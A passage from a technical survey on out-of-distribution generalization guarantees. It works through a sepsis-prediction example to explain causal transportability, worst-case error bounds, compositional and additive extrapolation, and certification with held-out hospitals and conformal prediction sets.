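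Vuong and colleagues state that nobody can verify these sufficient conditions from a limited number of domains. Each condition refers to something outside the data: the true causal features, the full range of spurious ones, or the complete list of harmless changes. They give the example of changing colour, which is harmless in many pictures but not in a picture of a traffic light. Deciding whether a change is harmless therefore requires knowledge of the subject.

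The first necessary condition is easier to check. If the hypothesis class is simple, data from held-out patients can show whether a predictor is close to the best at each source. The second condition holds if the representation discards nothing. Otherwise, source data cannot confirm it, because two causal features may be interchangeable at every source and differ only at the target. A representation that keeps only one of them would then look complete on the source data.

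Vuong and colleagues argue that popular training methods fail because they pursue a sufficient condition at the expense of a necessary one. For example, aligning the sources can raise the error on some of them when their label frequencies differ. Another method, the information bottleneck, trains the network to discard as much of the input as it can while still predicting the source labels. On PACS, when they increased the weight on this objective from 1 to 100, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 44.1% with sketches as the unseen style but hardly changed with photographs. This fits their explanation, since a network can label photographs and paintings by texture or colour and discard the shapes it would need for sketches. However, a single benchmark can't rule out other explanations, such as the large weight disrupting training.

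## Guarantees derived from an assumed causal diagram

Hospital staff often know of similarities and differences between two hospitals that are hard to see in the patients' records, such as that both laboratories use the same analyser, or that only one hospital gives frail patients preventive antibiotics. Causal diagrams allow such knowledge to be used in a proof.

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Each variable has a mechanism, a rule that sets its value from its direct causes and from unrecorded influences. A two-headed arrow joins two variables that share an unrecorded influence. In 2011 Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim extended these diagrams to several domains. Their selection diagram adds a selection node for each source, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism may differ at the target. The absence of an arrow from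 a selection node to a variable represents the assumption that the source and the target share that variable's mechanism.

### Combining data from two hospitals

Suppose frailty ($x$) affects the risk of sepsis ($y$), and sepsis affects the result of a blood test ($z$), so the diagram is $x \to y \to z$. Hospital A has the same analyser as the rural hospital but gives frail patients preventive antibiotics. Hospital B, like the rural hospital, has no such programme, but uses a different analyser. The share of frail patients may differ across all three hospitals. A's selection node therefore points to frailty and sepsis, and B's points to frailty and the test.

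| Hospital | Frail patients with sepsis | Positive tests among septic patients | Positive tests among other patients | Risk of sepsis for a frail patient with a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Rural | 20%, as at B | 90%, as at A | 10%, as at A | 69% |

Both sources put the risk in the last column at 50%, and so would a model trained on their pooled data. The diagram gives the right answer without any rural data. By Bayes' rule, and because frailty affects the test only through sepsis,

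$$P'(y \mid x, z) \;\propto\; P'(y \mid x)\,P'(z \mid y) \;=\; P_B(y \mid x)\,P_A(z \mid y),$$

where $P'$ is the rural distribution. For a frail patient with a positive test, the product is $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ with sepsis and $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ without it, so the risk is $0.18/0.26$, or 69%.

Each substitution relies on the rule that a conditional distribution is the same in both domains if the variables it conditions on block every path in the diagram from the selection node to the variable in question. Knowing a patient's frailty blocks the path from B's selection node through frailty to sepsis. A second path runs from the selection node to the test and back to sepsis. Because two arrows meet at the test, this path is closed while the test result is unknown and opens once it is known. So the rural hospital can use B's risk given frailty, but not B's risk given both frailty and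 the test. Pearl and Bareinboim showed that rules of this kind are complete, as *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) recounts, which means that if the rules produce no formula for a quantity, none exists. A quantity with a formula is called transportable.

Transportability can also bound the error. If 2% of B's non-frail patients have sepsis, the best rule for the rural hospital is to alert only for frail patients with a positive test. This rule misclassifies 10% of frail patients and 2% of the others, so its error is at most 10% whatever the share of frail patients.

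Whether a formula exists also depends on the model's inputs. In *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim point out that summarizing the inputs can destroy transportability, even under covariate shift. If one risk factor gives a 10% risk of sepsis and another gives 60%, the risk for a patient with exactly one of them depends on which factor is more common at the hospital. A model given only the number of risk factors doesn't have this information.

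### A diagram with no formula

*Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a small example in which transport is impossible. In hospital terms, suppose a treatment affects sepsis, and an unrecorded factor, such as the infection's severity, affects both. Hospital 1 has the same mechanism for sepsis as the target, but its doctors choose whom to treat in a different way. Hospital 2's doctors choose whom to treat as the target's do, but its mechanism for sepsis is different.

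With their numbers, a treated patient's risk of sepsis is about 6% at hospital 1 and 34% at the target. The mechanism for sepsis is identical at both, but the treated patients differ in the unrecorded factor. Other targets that fit the same diagram and source data have other risks, so no formula can give the right risk for all of them.

### When invariance can replace the diagram

Drawing a reliable diagram is often impossible. In *Transportable Representations*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim ask when invariance among the sources, the basis of methods such as invariant causal prediction, can replace it. Their graphical-invariance duality theorem concerns a representation $R$, which is any function of the inputs, and the probability of a positive label given $R$. It needs two assumptions:

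- Causal mechanistic stability: all domains have the same causal diagram, and every mechanism that is the same at all the sources is also the same at the target.
- r-faithfulness: if the probability of the label given $R$ is the same at two sources, the structure of the diagram is the reason, and the match is not a coincidence in which several differences cancel.

Under these assumptions, the source data determine the probability of the label given $R$ in the target domain if and only if this probability is the same in every source domain.

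To prove one direction, suppose that the probability is the same at all the sources but different at the target. Then some variable whose mechanism is different at the target must have an open path to the label. By stability, that mechanism also differs between two of the sources, so the same path is open when those two are compared. By r-faithfulness, the probability must then differ between them, which contradicts the assumption. For the other direction, suppose that the probability differs between two sources. Stability allows the target to be identical to either one, so the source data cannot determine the target's probability.

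The second direction shows that a prediction can be lost without a diagram. Frail patients with a negative test have a risk of 1.2% at hospital A and 5.9% at hospital B. Because these risks differ, the theorem gives no prediction from frailty and the test together, although the diagram gave an exact one. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give the example of economic data from the United States and China, with India as the target. India's economy is unlikely to be identical to either, but stability does not rule this out. In their simulation, pooled ERM did only slightly better than guessing, the best invariant predictor did better, and a formula derived from the diagram did best.

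With enough patients, we can use data from the sources to test whether the probability is the same at all of them. We cannot use that data to test stability, because stability concerns the target. For example, if every source has the same analyser, stability implies that the rural hospital has it too. The data also cannot rule out coincidences, such as the 50% that A and B share for frail patients with a positive test.

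The theorem also leads to an error bound. Suppose that at every source 30% of a model's alerts are false and 2% of the patients without an alert have sepsis. Under the two assumptions, both rates are the same at the target. The model's error there is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often it raises an alert, so it lies between 2% and 30%.

### The tightest bound when no formula exists

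In the treatment example, many target domains are consistent with the diagram and the source data. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2024) compute a guarantee that holds for all of them, namely the largest error that a given predictor can have on any one.

The method must search through all possible unrecorded influences, which a construction by Balke and Pearl from the 1990s makes easy in the treatment example. However complicated the influences on sepsis are, each patient belongs to one of four types: those who get sepsis whether or not they are treated, those who never get it, those who get it only if treated, and those who get it only if untreated. The method can then represent a hospital as a table of eight probabilities, one for each combination of type and treatment.

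The search maximizes the predictor's error at the target, subject to these constraints:

- The tables for hospitals 1 and 2 reproduce the data from those hospitals.
- The four types are as common at the target as at hospital 1.
- The share of treated patients at the target is the same as at hospital 2.

The error and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so a computer can find the maximum error exactly. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the same approach gives the smallest error bound that holds for every compatible target, for any selection diagram whose recorded variables take finitely many values.

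For larger diagrams, the tables become too big to use. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes has $2^{1024}$ types. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore replace each mechanism with a neural network that takes the direct causes and random noise as inputs. Two variables joined by a two-headed arrow share some of their noise, and domains that share a mechanism share its network. Training fits the networks to the source data while making the predictor's error at the target as large as possible. To save work, their algorithm, Neural-TR, first learns every transportable part directly from the sources, then searches only over the rest.

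A second algorithm, causal robust optimization, is designed to find the predictor with the smallest worst-case error. It starts with any predictor, uses Neural-TR to construct a target on which that predictor does badly, and adds a sample from this target to a collection. It then trains a new predictor to minimize the largest error over the collection, as min-max ERM does over real sources. It repeats these steps until the predictor's error on the newest target is barely higher than its largest error over the collection. Given unlimited source data and perfect searches, the final predictor's worst-case error is within a user-chosen tolerance of the smallest possible.

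### How reliable the computed bounds are

The condition that the searches be perfect is important. In the treatment example, causal robust optimization selects the predictor that predicts sepsis in exactly the untreated patients. Its error is 9.5% at hospital 1 and 5.5% at hospital 2. Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst-case error of 0.18 for this predictor, but the exact maximum under their constraints is 0.96.

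A simple case shows that 0.18 cannot be right. At hospital 1, 23% of patients get sepsis. The hospital's data can be reproduced exactly if the treatment has no effect and doctors there mostly treat patients who would stay healthy anyway. At the target, doctors treat 14% of patients, as at hospital 2, and they might choose all of them from the 23% who get sepsis. The predictor is then wrong about all the treated patients and about the 77% who are untreated and healthy, so its error is 91%. Hospital 2's data do not rule this out, because its mechanism for sepsis may be different. The other three possible predictors (sepsis in exactly the treated patients, in everyone or in no one) have worst-case errors at least as large, so guessing at random would have a lower worst-case error than any of them.

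A guarantee needs a number at least as high as the true maximum, but a search that misses the maximum gives a lower one. Something similar happens in another of their simulations, where ten causes and an unrecorded factor determine the label. The unrecorded factor also influences a feature $W$, and another feature $Z$ copies the label 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise. The mechanisms of the ten causes and of $W$ may change.

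| The predictor uses | Error at the two sources | Worst case according to the search | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and $W$ | 1% and 4% | 90% | 100% |
| The causes only | 20% and 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% and 5% | 5% | 10% |

The exact value for $Z$ is 10% because $W$ could always be wrong in the target domain, and $Z$ copies $W$ 10% of the time. The search still ranked the three predictors correctly. It also showed that a predictor based on an effect of the label can be safer than one based on its causes. In a simulated hospital example about Alzheimer's disease, where the mechanism behind blood pressure could change, predictors that used blood pressure fell to chance level in the worst case, while one that used a symptom did better.

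The method is more reliable on Colored MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits in red or green. The label is whether the digit is at least five, and colour matches the label 90% of the time at one source and 80% at the other. The diagram allows only the choice of colour to change. The worst target therefore gives each label the colour on which the model makes more mistakes, and it can be found without searching over unrecorded factors. The worst-case error was about 0.95 for pooled ERM, 0.90 for group distributionally robust optimization and 0.65 for invariant risk minimization.

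Causal robust optimization reached an error of 0.25, the best possible because a quarter of the labels in the standard version of this data set are randomly wrong. Its first constructed target linked green to the larger digits, so the next predictor relied on colour. The second target reversed the link, so a predictor trained on both had to use the shape of the digit. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal because only their method received the diagram.

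### Which parts of a diagram data can refute

Some of a diagram's implications concern only the sources, so source data can test them. If the diagram $x \to y \to z$ is right, frail septic patients test positive as often as other septic patients, and labelled records from either hospital could refute this. If a third hospital is also assumed to have the same analyser as the rural hospital, its test must behave like the one at hospital A. But source data cannot refute the claim that the rural hospital has A's analyser, so evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as the laboratory's purchase records.

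Unlabelled rural records can refute the diagram but not confirm it. The formula implies that 26% of frail rural patients and 11.6% of the others test positive, so a clearly different result would show that an assumption is wrong. But suppose sepsis is twice as common in both groups as the diagram implies, and the analyser detects only 50% of cases instead of 90%. The shares of positive tests would be the same, but the alert rule would be wrong about 26% of frail patients instead of 10%.

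Unrecorded common causes are especially hard to rule out. Any data on treatment and sepsis from a single hospital fit both a diagram with the two-headed arrow and one without it. Without the arrow, hospital 1's risk of 6% would hold exactly at the target, but with it, even the best predictor in the example has a worst-case error of 0.96. If two hospitals share the mechanism for sepsis but treat different patients, and the risk among treated patients differs between them, the diagram without the arrow is wrong. An equal risk would be weaker evidence that the diagram is right, because differences can cancel. When in doubt, adding an arrow is safe because it only enlarges the set of possible targets, but with enough arrows the bound becomes useless.

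Labelled target data can partly replace the diagram. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* proposes trying every possible diagram without unrecorded common causes and keeping the predictor that does best on a labelled target sample. With $L$ mechanisms and $n$ labelled records, this raises the expected loss by at most order $\sqrt{L^3 \log L / n}$. For ten mechanisms, reducing this bound to 0.1 takes about 230,000 records, ignoring constants.

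Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that diagrams are hard to draw for images and text. In *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) therefore assume only a very simple diagram, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the input and the label. The label depends on the input and this factor in the same way in every domain. Their method searches for the worst target domain by changing how a network's representation reflects the unrecorded factor. It also requires the changed representations to correspond to inputs that occur in the target domain, which they state nobody can verify without target inputs.

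The method's accuracy was 76.0% on Colored MNIST when the link between colour and label was reversed in the target domain, while 14 existing methods scored about 10%. On PACS it averaged 84.6%, slightly below the 85.5% of pooled ERM. The paper suggests that the method's assumption holds only approximately on PACS, because an outline that people recognize as one object in a sketch may look like another in a photograph.

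## Targets reached by known transformations or by new combinations of known factors

A causal diagram shows which mechanisms two hospitals share, but sometimes people know instead how a new hospital's records can differ from the ones they already have. A radiologist may know that some hospitals store their X-rays sideways, or a pharmacist may know that rural patients take together two drugs that the source hospitals gave only separately. Such a target may contain no record that resembles a source record, and its distribution may be far from every mixture of the sources. A proof of generalization is still possible if the target's records are built in a known way from source records or their parts.

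### Known transformations

*Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) starts from one source distribution $D$ and a known set $\mathcal{T}$ of maps from inputs to inputs. Each map $T$ defines a target $T(D)$ by applying $T$ to every input and leaving its label unchanged.

Suppose that all X-rays at a source hospital are upright, while other hospitals may store theirs rotated by any whole number of degrees. The 360 rotations define 360 targets. The learner needs no data from these targets, because it can rotate each source X-ray itself. It then chooses the predictor with the lowest error on the worst rotation:

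$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \max_{T\in\mathcal{T}} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf{1}[h(T(x_i))\neq y_i].$$

This is min-max ERM with transformed copies of one source in place of several sources.

If every predictor's measured error on every rotation is within $\eta$ of its true error, the chosen predictor's worst error is at most $2\eta$ above the lowest possible. This is because the chosen predictor's measured error can be up to $\eta$ too low and the best predictor's up to $\eta$ too high. For 1,000 predictors and 360 rotations, Hoeffding's inequality gives $\eta = 0.05$ with 95% confidence from about 3,300 X-rays, compared with about 2,100 for upright X-rays alone. The number of X-rays needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rotations, whereas multi-distribution learning needs records from every domain.

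For infinite sets, Montasser and colleagues prove that the worst error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of examples is of order

$$\frac{\text{VCdim}(\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The class $\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T}$ contains every predictor that applies a map from $\mathcal{T}$ and then a hypothesis from $\mathcal{H}$. Its VC dimension can be arbitrarily large even when that of $\mathcal{H}$ is 1. In some of those cases, every learner that must return a member of $\mathcal{H}$ needs as many examples as the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T}$.

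Rotating or shifting an image is linear in its pixel values, so $T$ acts as a matrix. If a network computes $h(x) = f(Wx)$ and its first layer $W$ can be any matrix, then $h(Tx) = f((WT)x)$ is another network in the same class, so linear maps do not increase the VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues also list convolutional networks as an example, but the argument has a gap there. The first layer of a convolutional network must apply the same small pattern of weights all over the image, and a linear map that blacks out half of the image breaks that pattern.

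A longer list of maps protects against more targets but can lead to a worse choice of predictor. In an example from the paper, one predictor has errors of 1%, 1% and 49% under three maps, and another has 49% under all three. Both have the same worst error, so the min-max rule may choose the second. Montasser and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, which makes the error low under as many maps as possible. It would choose the first predictor, but a hospital whose data match the third map would still get an error of 49%.

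Engineers often add the rotated images to the training set, which is called data augmentation. This works if some predictor in the class is right about every rotated image. Otherwise, training minimizes the average error over rotations rather than the largest. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) shows that augmentation can reduce accuracy on the source distribution. Suppose one predictor is perfect on upright X-rays but wrong about half of the upside-down ones, and another is wrong about 10% of both. Training on equal numbers of each selects the second predictor, which is less accurate than the first if every future X-ray is upright but more accurate if many are upside down. The paper's guarantees concern only the source distribution, so they do not cover a hospital that stores its images upside down.

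The source hospital can measure a model's error at every angle by rotating held-out X-rays. This works only if the transformation leaves the labels unchanged. Rotating an X-ray doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia, but mirroring it changes which lung appears affected. Data from a second hospital can test whether the list of transformations is complete. If a model errs on 5% of images at every angle but on 15% at the second hospital, the two hospitals differ by more than rotation. Even if the error at the second hospital were also 5%, the rural hospital could still differ from the source in other ways.

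### Sums of separate effects

New combinations of familiar features are a different way to leave the range of the source data. Suppose that a severity score depends on whether a patient is frail and whether the bacteria resist antibiotics, and that no source hospital has had a frail patient with resistant bacteria. The average scores are:

| | Ordinary bacteria | Resistant bacteria |
|---|---|---|
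| Not frail | 10 | 17 |
| Frail | 14 | not observed |

If the average score is a sum $f_1(\text{frailty}) + f_2(\text{bacteria})$, frailty adds 4 points whichever bacteria the patient has, so the missing average is $17 + 4 = 21$. If each observed average is off by at most 0.5, the prediction is off by at most 1.5. This holds even at a hospital where every patient has the unseen combination.

The guarantee fails if frailty and resistance interact. With each feature coded as 0 or 1, the interaction adds a term $c \cdot \text{frailty} \cdot \text{resistance}$ to the average. This term is zero in all three observed corners, so every value of $c$ fits the source data equally well. The true average in the fourth corner is $21 + c$, and more patients from the observed corners would not help estimate it.

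*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) proves that models of the form $\sum_i f_i(x_i)$ can extrapolate to unseen domains, where each $f_i$ is any function of one feature or a small group of features. Each feature or group must have nearly the same distribution at the source and the target, but their joint distribution may change a lot. The features must also have a well-conditioned covariance, which means roughly that no feature is nearly a linear combination of the others.

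The second condition matters because errors in the effects of nearly duplicate features can be hard to detect in the source data. Suppose a fitted model overstates the effect of frailty and understates that of resistance by the same amount. The two errors cancel in patients who have both features. If each feature is present in half of source patients and only 5% of patients have one without the other, the errors affect predictions only for that 5%. At a target where each feature is still present in half of patients but every patient has exactly one, the mean squared error can be 20 times as large. If no source patient had one feature without the other, there would be no limit on how much larger the target error could be. Dong and Ma call their assumptions stylized.

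For a yes-or-no label, one must also choose the scale on which the features' effects add. Suppose the risk of sepsis is 2% with neither feature, 10% with frailty alone and 20% with resistance alone. Adding the increases in risk gives patients with both features a risk of 28%. Adding the increases in log-odds, as in logistic regression, gives them a risk of 58%. Both models fit the three observed groups perfectly, so data from those groups cannot show which is right.

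Source data cannot test additivity in these two-by-two examples, because an additive model fits any three averages exactly. Larger tables can make a test possible. With ten levels of each feature, an additive model has only 19 free parameters for 100 combinations. If the sources contain 30 of these combinations, the hospitals can fit the model to some and test it on the others. A clear failure would refute additivity, but success would not rule out an interaction among the 70 unseen combinations.

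The sum can also apply to hidden variables instead of the outcome. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) assumes that each perturbation, such as a dose of a drug, shifts a hidden representation, and that the shifts add up. Under further conditions, the data determine the full distribution of outcomes for any unseen perturbation that is a linear combination of observed ones.

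### Predicting an interaction from one factor at a time

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, show that under strong assumptions a learner can predict some interactions without ever seeing two factors together. Their idea is to use the variation among records that have the same inputs. In a simple case, the response is

$$Y = g(x_1 + x_2 + \varepsilon),$$

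where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 if a sample receives the first or second drug and 0 otherwise, $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, and $g$ is an increasing function that the learner does not know.

Suppose the true $g$ is the exponential function. Among untreated samples, the median response is 1, and the 84th percentile, where $\varepsilon = 1$, is 2.72. Either drug alone raises the median to 2.72, so each has the same effect as one unit of noise. Both drugs together should have the effect of two units, which raises the median to 7.39, the 97.7th percentile of untreated samples. Adding the separate effects would give only $2.72 + 2.72 - 1 = 4.44$. The combined effect can be predicted because untreated samples with unusually high noise include responses at levels that neither drug alone reaches for a typical sample. This would not work if the noise were measurement error added after $g$.

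The general model adds separate effects and several interaction terms:

$$Y = \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_k g_k\big(\beta_k^\top x + h_k(\varepsilon)\big).$$

Šola and colleagues prove that data in which only one factor is active at a time determine the whole model, and therefore the response to every combination of levels within the observed ranges. The main conditions are that the interaction part always increases with the noise, that the noise enters different terms in sufficiently different ways, and that each $g_k$ comes from a restricted family built from exponentials and polynomials. The neural network they use in practice does not enforce all of these conditions.

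Single-drug data can refute part of the model. In the example, either drug alone should multiply both the median and the spread of responses by 2.72. But an extra term that appears only when both drugs are present would again not show up in these data, so testing for it requires data on some combinations.

Two large collections of cancer-drug experiments provide such tests. In the first, Šola and colleagues trained on 11,856 single-drug measurements and predicted 358,560 measurements of combinations. Their method had a mean squared error of 1.05, compared with 1.68 for a neural network restricted to sums and 2.52 for an ordinary one. These errors are in units of the variance of the single-drug responses, so even the best predictions were rather poor. In the second collection, of 101 drugs, the sum had the lower error, 0.73 against 0.82. An interaction model is therefore not always better,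 and one could not have told from the single-drug data alone which model to use.

### New combinations of attributes

So far the learner has known which factors are present, but a classifier often has to recognize them in an image. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) uses Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pictured against water or land. Each combination of bird and background acts as a domain. The training data contain three of the four combinations, and the missing one, waterbirds on land, appears at test time.

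They assume that the pictures in a combination $z = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$ of attribute values follow an additive energy distribution,

$$p(x\mid z) = \frac{1}{Z(z)}\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^m E_i(x,z_i)\Big),$$

where the energy $E_i(x, z_i)$ is low if picture $x$ fits the value $z_i$, and $Z(z)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A picture is likely in a combination only if it fits the bird and the background together. This distribution must stay the same at test time, while the frequency of each combination may change.

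Energies add in the same way as the severity scores, so the energy of a waterbird on land is that of a waterbird on water plus that of a landbird on land, minus that of a landbird on water. In terms of probabilities,

$$p(x\mid \text{waterbird, land}) \propto \frac{p(x\mid \text{waterbird, water})\; p(x\mid \text{landbird, land})}{p(x\mid \text{landbird, water})}.$$

The result is generally not a mixture of the observed domains, so it can lie outside the convex hull of the source distributions.

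The same calculation works for a blood test. Suppose the old analyser gives a positive result for 60% of septic patients and 10% of others, and the new one does so for 20% of patients without sepsis. Only a screening clinic with no septic patients has used the new analyser. The odds that it gives a positive result for a septic patient are then $1.5 \times 0.25 / 0.111 \approx 3.4$, a probability of 77%. If a rural hospital uses the new analyser and 20% of its patients are septic, a patient who tests positive has a 49% risk of sepsis. A flexible model trained on the pooled data would put that risk at zero, because no source patient tested on the new analyser had sepsis.

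Estimating the probabilities of whole images is very hard, so compositional risk minimization trains a classifier instead. The classifier scores each combination by adding the negative energies of its attributes, the logarithm of its training frequency, and a learned correction for $Z(z)$. After training, the method uses the training images to calculate the correction for unseen combinations. It then replaces the training frequencies with those expected at test time, or with equal frequencies if those are unknown. Mahajan and colleagues prove that if the trained classifier is exactly right on the training distribution and the test frequencies are correct, the adjusted classifier is exactly right for every unseen combination within reach.

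### Which combinations are within reach

Each attribute value can be written as a list of zeros with a single 1, and joining the lists for all attributes gives one vector per combination. An unseen combination is within reach if its vector is a weighted sum of observed vectors, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. For waterbirds on land, the weights are $1$ for waterbirds on water, $1$ for landbirds on land and $-1$ for landbirds on water. Mahajan and colleagues call the set of combinations that can be formed this way the discrete affine hull.

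With two attributes, such as bird species and background, one can find the hull by marking the observed combinations in a grid and linking any two marks in the same row or column. The hull contains every combination of a row and a column from the same linked group. Suppose sparrows and crows appear only on grass or sand, and gulls and ducks only on water or snow. The hull then excludes a sparrow on snow. Adding pictures of crows on water would link the two groups, and the hull would then contain all 16 combinations.

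Without that link, no amount of data from the observed combinations can determine the sum of energies for a sparrow on snow. Adding any function of the picture to the energies of sparrow and crow and subtracting it from those of grass and sand changes that sum but leaves the sums for all observed combinations the same.

Training requires only a small fraction of the possible combinations. With five attributes of 100 values each, there are 10 billion combinations, and 496 well-chosen ones are enough to reach all of them. For $m$ attributes with $d$ values each, where $d$ is large, a random sample of $2c(md + d\log d)$ combinations is enough with probability above $1 - 1/c$. For 95% confidence, that is about 38,000 combinations in this example. Combinations that include a value never seen in training, such as a new background, cannot be reached.

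### Experiments with a missing combination

Mahajan and colleagues removed one combination at a time from the training and validation data of several benchmarks. They then measured accuracy on the combination where each model did worst, averaged here over the choice of what to remove:

| Benchmark | Pooled ERM | Group distributionally robust optimization | Compositional risk minimization | The same, with nothing removed |
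|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 42.3% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (faces) | 39.0% | 67.8% | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 7.5% | 34.3% | 58.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 55.9% | 61.6% | 67.9% | 70.0% |

The advantage over methods that adjust a classifier's scores for group frequencies was sometimes much smaller. On Waterbirds, one such method reached 75.5% accuracy. Using the learned correction for unseen combinations instead of the calculated one greatly reduced accuracy on Waterbirds, to 55.7%. On CelebA, the lead over the next best method grew from 14 to 28.9 percentage points when the number of attributes increased from two to five.

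If the additive energy assumption were exactly true and data were unlimited, removing a reachable combination from the training data would not lower performance. In practice, performance fell by about 7 points on Waterbirds and CelebA and 16 on MultiNLI. Limited data may explain some of this loss, but the assumption may also hold only approximately, and these results are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

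The experiments could test the missing combination only because the researchers had held it out. Someone who has only three of the four Waterbirds groups cannot test the assumption, since any three distributions with the same range of possible pictures fit it exactly. With more combinations than the minimum, a developer can hold out each one that can be predicted from the rest and compare the prediction with the real data. This also requires attribute labels for every record.

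Success on many combinations may not predict success on those nobody has observed, because these are often missing for a reason. For example, doctors avoid prescribing some drugs together because they interact, so adding up the drugs' separate effects is most likely to be accurate for the combinations that do appear in hospital records.

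## Checking a trained model with held-out domains and with unlabelled target data

The guarantees so far assume a condition on the domains and derive how well a trained model will do. A developer with a finished model can also test it, either at hospitals not used in training or on unlabelled records from the hospital that wants to use it. The proofs for these tests are shorter because most of them concern one fixed model instead of a whole hypothesis class. The tests still require assumptions about the target, especially its labels.

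### Fresh hospitals

Suppose a model's error is above 5% at a share $\gamma$ of all hospitals. If the developer draws $n$ new hospitals at random from this population, the chance that none of them has an error above 5% is $(1-\gamma)^n$. If none does, the developer can rule out every $\gamma$ for which this chance is below 0.05. So with 95% confidence,

$$\gamma \leq 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With three hospitals the bound is 63%, so three good results are compatible with a model that fails at more than half of hospitals. With 59 hospitals the bound falls to 5%. If the developer allows for one failure among the test hospitals, a 5% bound requires 93 hospitals.

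Neither the VC dimension nor the number of hypotheses appears in this bound, because the developer fixed the model before drawing the hospitals. For the same reason, the bound excludes hospitals that helped to select the model. Suppose a developer has 20 models, each of which fails at 70% of hospitals, independently of the others. Each has a 2.7% chance of passing at three random hospitals, but there is a 42% chance that at least one of the 20 does. A developer who picked that model and reported the 63% bound would be wrong. Dividing the allowed 5% error probability by the number of candidates corrects for the selection. With 20 candidates and 59 hospitals, this raises the bound on the failure rate from 5% to 9.7%.

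A certificate from a successful test also does not cover a model later retrained with the test hospitals added to its training data. Training on all hospitals but one and testing on the one left out, for each hospital in turn, gives no such certificate either, because each test evaluates a different model.

In practice the developer has only a sample of patients from each hospital. Suppose each of 59 hospitals supplies 100 diagnosed patients, and the model is wrong about at most five at each. A hospital with a true error of 6% would fail this test only 56% of the time. Dividing the original 5% bound by 0.56 gives a corrected bound of 8.9% on the share of hospitals with a true error above 6%. Hospitals with a true error above 10% would fail more than 94% of the time, so the bound on their share is 5.3%. More patients per hospital would bring both bounds closer to 5%, but getting below 5% would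 require more hospitals.

This check uses real diagnoses, so it accounts for changes in how a reading relates to the diagnosis, as long as those changes occur in the population the test hospitals were drawn from. It still assumes that the rural hospital is a random draw from that population, which is the meta-distribution assumption again.

### Prediction sets for a new hospital

If no single answer is reliable everywhere, a model can return a set of answers that usually contains the right one. Conformal prediction is a standard way to choose the size of these sets. Suppose a model predicts a severity score, and 19 fresh patients come from the same population as the next one. The next patient's prediction error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so with probability at least 95% it is no larger than the largest of the other 19. An interval that extends this far on either side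 of the prediction therefore contains the true score with probability at least 95%. This holds even for a bad model, but its intervals will be wide.

The argument fails for a new hospital because patients at one hospital resemble each other more than they resemble patients elsewhere. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, fix this by treating whole hospitals as the units. They assume that the hospitals, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that the patients within each hospital are also exchangeable. Random draws from a meta-distribution satisfy both assumptions.

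Their method trains the model on some hospitals and keeps $K$ others for calibration. Each calibration hospital gets a total weight of $1/(K+1)$, divided equally among its patients, so a large hospital counts no more than a small one. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to an imaginary infinite error, which stands in for the new hospital. The threshold $T$ is the smallest number such that errors up to $T$ carry a weight of at least $1-\alpha$. The set for a new patient contains every answer within $T$ of the prediction, and

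$$1-\alpha \leq \Pr[\text{the set contains the true answer}] \leq 1-\alpha+\frac{2}{K+1},$$

where the upper limit requires that no two errors are equal.

The infinite error makes the prediction sets larger when there are few hospitals. With eight calibration hospitals, the finite errors have a total weight of $8/9$, which is below 90%, so a 90% set must contain every possible answer. Nine hospitals are enough for a finite threshold. With 20, the threshold must cover 94.5% of calibration patients, weighted by hospital, to guarantee 90% coverage at a new hospital. An older method in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018), which constructs a set within each hospital and then combines them, needs 39 hospitals for a useful 90% set.

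This is only an average guarantee, so 90% sets could still miss the right answer for every patient at one hospital in ten. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, instead require that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the sets contain the right answer for a share of at least $1-\alpha$ of the patients observed at the new hospital. Their simplest method finds, for each calibration hospital, the threshold that would cover slightly more than this share of its patients, then takes a high quantile of these thresholds. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 19 calibration hospitals, that quantile is the largest of the 19 thresholds.

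This guarantee needs only 19 hospitals, while the earlier certificate needed 59, because its 5% is an average over all possible draws of 19 hospitals. It is the chance that a new hospital turns out worse than all 19. After an unlucky draw, the share of hospitals worse than all 19 could be much larger than 5%. With 95% confidence, the developer can conclude only that this share is at most 14.6%.

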